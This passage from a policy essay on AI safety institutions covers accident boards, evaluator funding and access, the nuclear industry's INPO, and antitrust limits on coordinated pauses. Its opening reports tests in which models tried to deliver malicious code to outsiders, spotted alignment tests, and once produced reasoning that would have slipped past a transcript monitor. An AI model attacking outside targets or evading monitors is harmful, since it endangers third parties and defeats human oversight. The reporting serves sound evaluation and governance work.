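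The problem affected more than one model. In a separate experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The six other models tried this in 0 to 8 percent. The low scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models far more often identified the scenarios as possible alignment tests. These models may be safer, or better at recognising the test.

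Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, starting from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That is plausible, but an outsider should check it. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

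The two investigations' matching findings are useful evidence, but weaker than they look, because the teams shared findings as they worked, and AISI was examining its own test and Anthropic its own product. AISI is giving METR, the non-profit evaluator, access to the transcripts for an independent review. METR is also investigating Anthropic's separate incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff, but that arrangement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic has to consent to any extension.

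### What changed after the investigation

AISI changed its own practice quickly. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The October investigation recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation. This would make a good clause in an evaluation standard. Under it, a model that attacked someone outside the exercise would fail even if it suspected it was being tested.

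AISI addressed its advice to evaluators in general, so no standards body has to consider that clause. An investigator following the NTSB's procedure would have named a recipient and published the recipient's answer. AISI doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop good practice with industry, which could later inform formal standards.

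### Proposals for an accident board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. Others have since suggested similar bodies for AI. In most versions, an independent board with no power to punish anyone would choose the most important incidents, collect evidence, publish the causes and send recommendations to developers, regulators and standards committees.

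A board could also compare incidents across companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed cases in which models acted against outside systems during tests. Each company mostly studies its own incidents, so it may mistake a weakness common to all of their tests for a one-off mistake. A board with all the transcripts could tell a standards committee which requirement would have prevented the most incidents.

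The United States has tried something similar for hacking. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to enter government networks. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022. Its members were officials and private security experts who served part-time.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers read American officials' email on Microsoft's cloud. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, later realised it was wrong, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue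 in the report.

But the board had no power to demand documents, so it depended on companies' cooperation. Some of its members worked for technology companies and had to stay out of cases that involved their employers or competitors. It never reviewed the SolarWinds intrusion, which had prompted its creation.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and the work stopped. The new administration didn't need Congress's permission because an executive order had created the board. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) by statute, and it has so far survived every attempt to close it. An AI accident board would also need a statute, as well as full-time investigators and the power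 to demand evidence.

### Getting evidence, finding causes and publishing them

The most serious objection to a board is that developers hold nearly all the evidence. AISI gets models under voluntary agreements. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Even with full transcripts, AISI couldn't examine how Anthropic had trained the model.

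A legal power to demand evidence would help only if the evidence still existed. Companies replace models every few months and may delete logs sooner. The AI Act's ban on altering a system before telling the authorities is a good start. An accident law could go further by making the developer keep the exact model, its settings and its logs until the board allowed their deletion.

Sceptics also doubt that a board could reproduce the causes of an incident, and AISI's experience partly supports them. GPT-6 Astra treated its surroundings as fake so often that the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. They also relied heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

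A board can often recommend a good precaution before it understands the cause. AISI restricted internet access and added live monitoring three weeks before it published its findings on the model's reasoning. Those precautions would limit the damage whether the model was confused about its target or indifferent to it.

Publishing a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers see the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. The public report describes the experiments, error rates and recommendations without identifying the maintainer.

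The yearly summaries in the American laws leave out much more. To decide which clause to rewrite, a committee needs to know which requirement failed, whether the developer or evaluator had followed it, and what wording would have worked. A statement that developers lost control of four models last year includes none of these details. A board could usually publish them all while keeping the method of attack secret, and show the full file to a few committee members with security clearance.

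## Giving a safety body independence, access and influence

An accident board could write an excellent report on a rogue AI agent and still change nothing, because the developer chose which logs the board saw or because the official who received the report had no duty to reply. The founders of a safety body can prevent many of these problems when they decide who appoints its leaders, who funds it, whether it has a right to see models, whether it can afford good staff, who must respond to its findings, and how hard it is to abolish.

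### Who appoints the board

Public members must outnumber industry members on the board of FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. That helps, but in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift". Over the years, public members can acquire new conflicts of interest and the board's priorities can shift as a result, changes that a count of seats at appointment won't detect.

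Congress was stricter with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The SEC appoints all five members. Exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, and no member may share in an accounting firm's profits. Auditors therefore have little control over the board, but politicians have more. The SEC removed the chair in 2021 and another resigned at its request in 2025, each time soon after a new president took office.

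Hassabis's proposed AI body would have a majority of independent members, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, but his essay doesn't specify who would choose them. If the developers did, the majority would be a much weaker safeguard. A chief executive hired by AI companies will also find it hard to fail their models. The three companies planning SAFA, the industry standards body, have already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming its chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

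### Who pays

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work three ways, with separate money for each part:

- **Specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would have no funding from AI companies.
- **Shared test equipment** would be the industry's responsibility, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations** would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. The research organisation RAND, which has experience with classified work, might pair up with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

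Under this arrangement, a developer that dislikes a strict new test can't threaten the budget of the people who wrote it. Shared equipment would also make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

Hassabis would instead rely mostly on industry to pay for both researchers and testing. He has a good point about testing, because it could be expensive. If each attempt at the hospital hacking test costs $200 in computing, the 1,170 attempts would cost $234,000. Running 20 tests of that size on each of ten models every quarter would cost about $187 million a year, more than 13 times the Chemical Safety Board's budget.

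Writing the specifications is much cheaper. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $25 million a year, which a government or a few foundations could afford. These figures are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the cost of computing to justify letting developers fund the specifications. The writers would still need to try their drafts on real models, so their charter should reserve time for them on the shared equipment. Otherwise, the companies could hold back their work by withholding computing power instead of money.

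Funding without ties to AI companies can be hard to find. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, points out that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture, another of its evaluators, at $1 billion over five years. A family connection doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but an evaluator paid $200 million a year has an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

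A compulsory levy is probably the best compromise. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee on public companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, and the SEC approves its budget. An auditor that resents an inspection can't cut off the funds. A levy on AI developers would break the rule that none of their money should pay for specifications, but that rule exists to stop companies from threatening to withdraw funding, which they can't do when the payment is compulsory.

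### Whether access is a right or a favour

Britain's AISI has skilled staff and government funding, but it cannot require companies to give it access to their models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies usually grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, for one release at a time. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that even invited evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. It adds that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A law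 could list the model versions and training records an evaluator must receive, and the number of weeks it must have.

A right to access also needs to be backed by a serious penalty. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities kept PCAOB inspectors away from auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong whose clients sold shares in New York, and negotiations achieved little. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban those clients' shares from American markets if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access for the first time. A similar AI law could keep a model off the market until the evaluator confirmed that it had seen everything it needed.

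Without such a law, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a single multi-year agreement that commits a developer to provide both funding and access, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models the developer uses only internally. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic volunteered to let its evaluators in.

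### Whether the staff are good enough

The FAA had full legal authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, but its legal access didn't help much because too few officials understood the plane's flight-control software. The agency relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification work. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, an international review found that the FAA had not known enough about the software involved to assess it independently.

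AI evaluators have the same problem, and developers pay far more than governments do. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from treating evaluation as a stepping stone to a job at an AI company. But a long ban on working for developers would protect independence at the risk of putting off many of the people who know the models best.

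Understaffing can also let developers skip a compulsory test. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposal that would require NIST's AI centre to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a developer could avoid the test by releasing several models at once and overwhelming the testers.

### Who must answer, and who can close it down

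The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small US agency, checks the sites where the Energy Department handles nuclear weapons material. It can't order changes, but the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation within 45 days and publish a plan for carrying out those accepted. An AI law could copy this procedure almost word for word, but it would need to name the official who has to reply, because every company can easily ignore a recommendation addressed to "the industry".

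The same board's experience shows why a statute should guarantee access. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to sites and information. Congress changed the law the next year to strengthen the board's right to both.

A body that was not set up by statute has less protection. One department dismissed the whole Cyber Safety Review Board, and NIST's AI centre and AISI could also disappear without a vote of the legislature. Fladgate reports that in September the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AISI to have a basis in law.

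Even a statute can't guarantee a working board. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while a legal challenge continued. By autumn only one commissioner was left. Independent funding and a rule letting staff continue testing without a full board would limit the damage.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

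The American nuclear industry offers supporters of AI self-regulation a better model than FINRA. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

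About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, read records and interview managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the ratings but shares them at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where they all hear whose plants are worst. Borrowing engineers gives INPO inspectors who know the work, and the engineers take good ideas back to their own companies.

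Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all operators share the cost of a very large accident, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one careless company could ruin the rest.

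Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and by the following spring both the chairman and the president had left. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

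Safety improved after INPO began. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year two decades later. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so we can't credit INPO with all of the improvement. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

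AI developers meet only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

- **Peer inspection** has barely begun. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. Each would get the kind of connection that paying customers use, which is much less than two weeks inside a plant.
- **Shared ratings** don't exist. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models, so executives could dismiss a bad rating as a flawed test.
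- **Insurance** doesn't tie the companies together. No law makes Google pay if an OpenAI model causes a disaster.
- **Universal membership** looks unlikely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, ETV Bharat reports.
- **A regulator with clear powers** is missing in the United States. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases, but on unspecified criteria. Fear of the government can make companies cooperate, but they can't prepare for a rule they haven't seen.

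Frontier AI companies share some of the reputational risk. Amodei urged all of them to act as if the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face had happened to them. But most nuclear companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could help another plant without losing customers. Anthropic may lose sales if it shows OpenAI how to fix a model.

The chemical industry tried peer pressure without these supports. After the Bhopal disaster in India, American manufacturers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. SAFA as currently planned looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, because it has neither a regulator behind it nor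 a known penalty.

Lawmakers could add several of the missing conditions. They could require developers to contribute to a common fund for AI disasters, with higher payments for those that scored badly. They should also make more of the findings public than INPO does. Secret ratings may encourage engineers to be honest, but they also keep people who live near a badly run reactor from learning about it.

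### Antitrust law and release conditions

Competition also creates a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A promise among developers to hold back their models could count as one of these, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

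He applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test would lead its developer to stop work on it and other developers to pause similar models. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
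| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

The safest arrangement for a pause is also the weakest, because any developer can continue development. Firm commitments, checks and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also prove an agreement existed.

A safety motive may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it should be allowed to forbid competitive bidding because bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

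Setting standards can also break the law. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. They won by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the largest steel conduit maker could be liable to a competitor that made plastic conduit. If the founders of an AI standards body wrote a test that open-source models failed for reasons unrelated to safety, they could face a similar lawsuit.

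Amodei asked the government in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Days later Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate, so "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

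Amodei argued that some useful coordination is legally difficult without the government's permission, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which his company had been doing with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Several antitrust experts also pointed to an earlier official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

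Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because they are talking about different things. Companies probably don't need an exemption to publish a test or warn one another about a new attack, but they may need one to agree that nobody will release a model before March. Ferguson's suspicion is much more justified for an agreement to delay releases. By October the companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

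Clearer guidance would help with the easier cases. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration and didn't replace them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked that these cover AI safety. But federal guidance doesn't bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

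Congress could solve most of the problem by setting the release conditions itself. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its competitors, but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. Developers could still contribute test methods and data, while a public body decided which results should stop a release. That would also answer much of Ferguson's objection, provided the conditions didn't burden small companies whose models pose little danger.

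### A checklist for judging a safety body

Anyone assessing a safety body can start with four questions:

1. Who writes the standards, and who employs them?
2. Who can force a revision if the authors refuse?
3. Does the law guarantee access to the models?
4. What happens to a company that doesn't comply?

The table gives the answers for four bodies in early December 2026. SAFA's row describes a plan, so its founders can still improve it.

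| Body | Who writes | Who can force a revision | Guaranteed access | Result of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Volunteer experts whom national standards bodies appoint | Nobody directly; the Commission can restrict a citation or, in some cases, write its own specification | None, and they don't test models | The company loses the presumption of conformity and must show compliance another way |
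| NIST's AI centre | NIST staff, after public comment | The Commerce Secretary and the president | No; developers agree to it voluntarily | No penalty of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff, with industry | British ministers | No; Anthropic withheld a major model | None |
| SAFA, as planned | People working for the founding companies, as far as anyone has announced | Only the founders | Undecided, as is whether it will test models | Undecided |

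Of the four, CEN and CENELEC have the most influence over companies because an EU law gives their standards legal effect. The quickest improvement for NIST's AI centre and AISI would be a legal right to test frontier models before release, though this wouldn't change their role in writing standards. Before launching SAFA, its founders could give outsiders control of the board and sign contracts that guarantee access, without waiting for a legislature.
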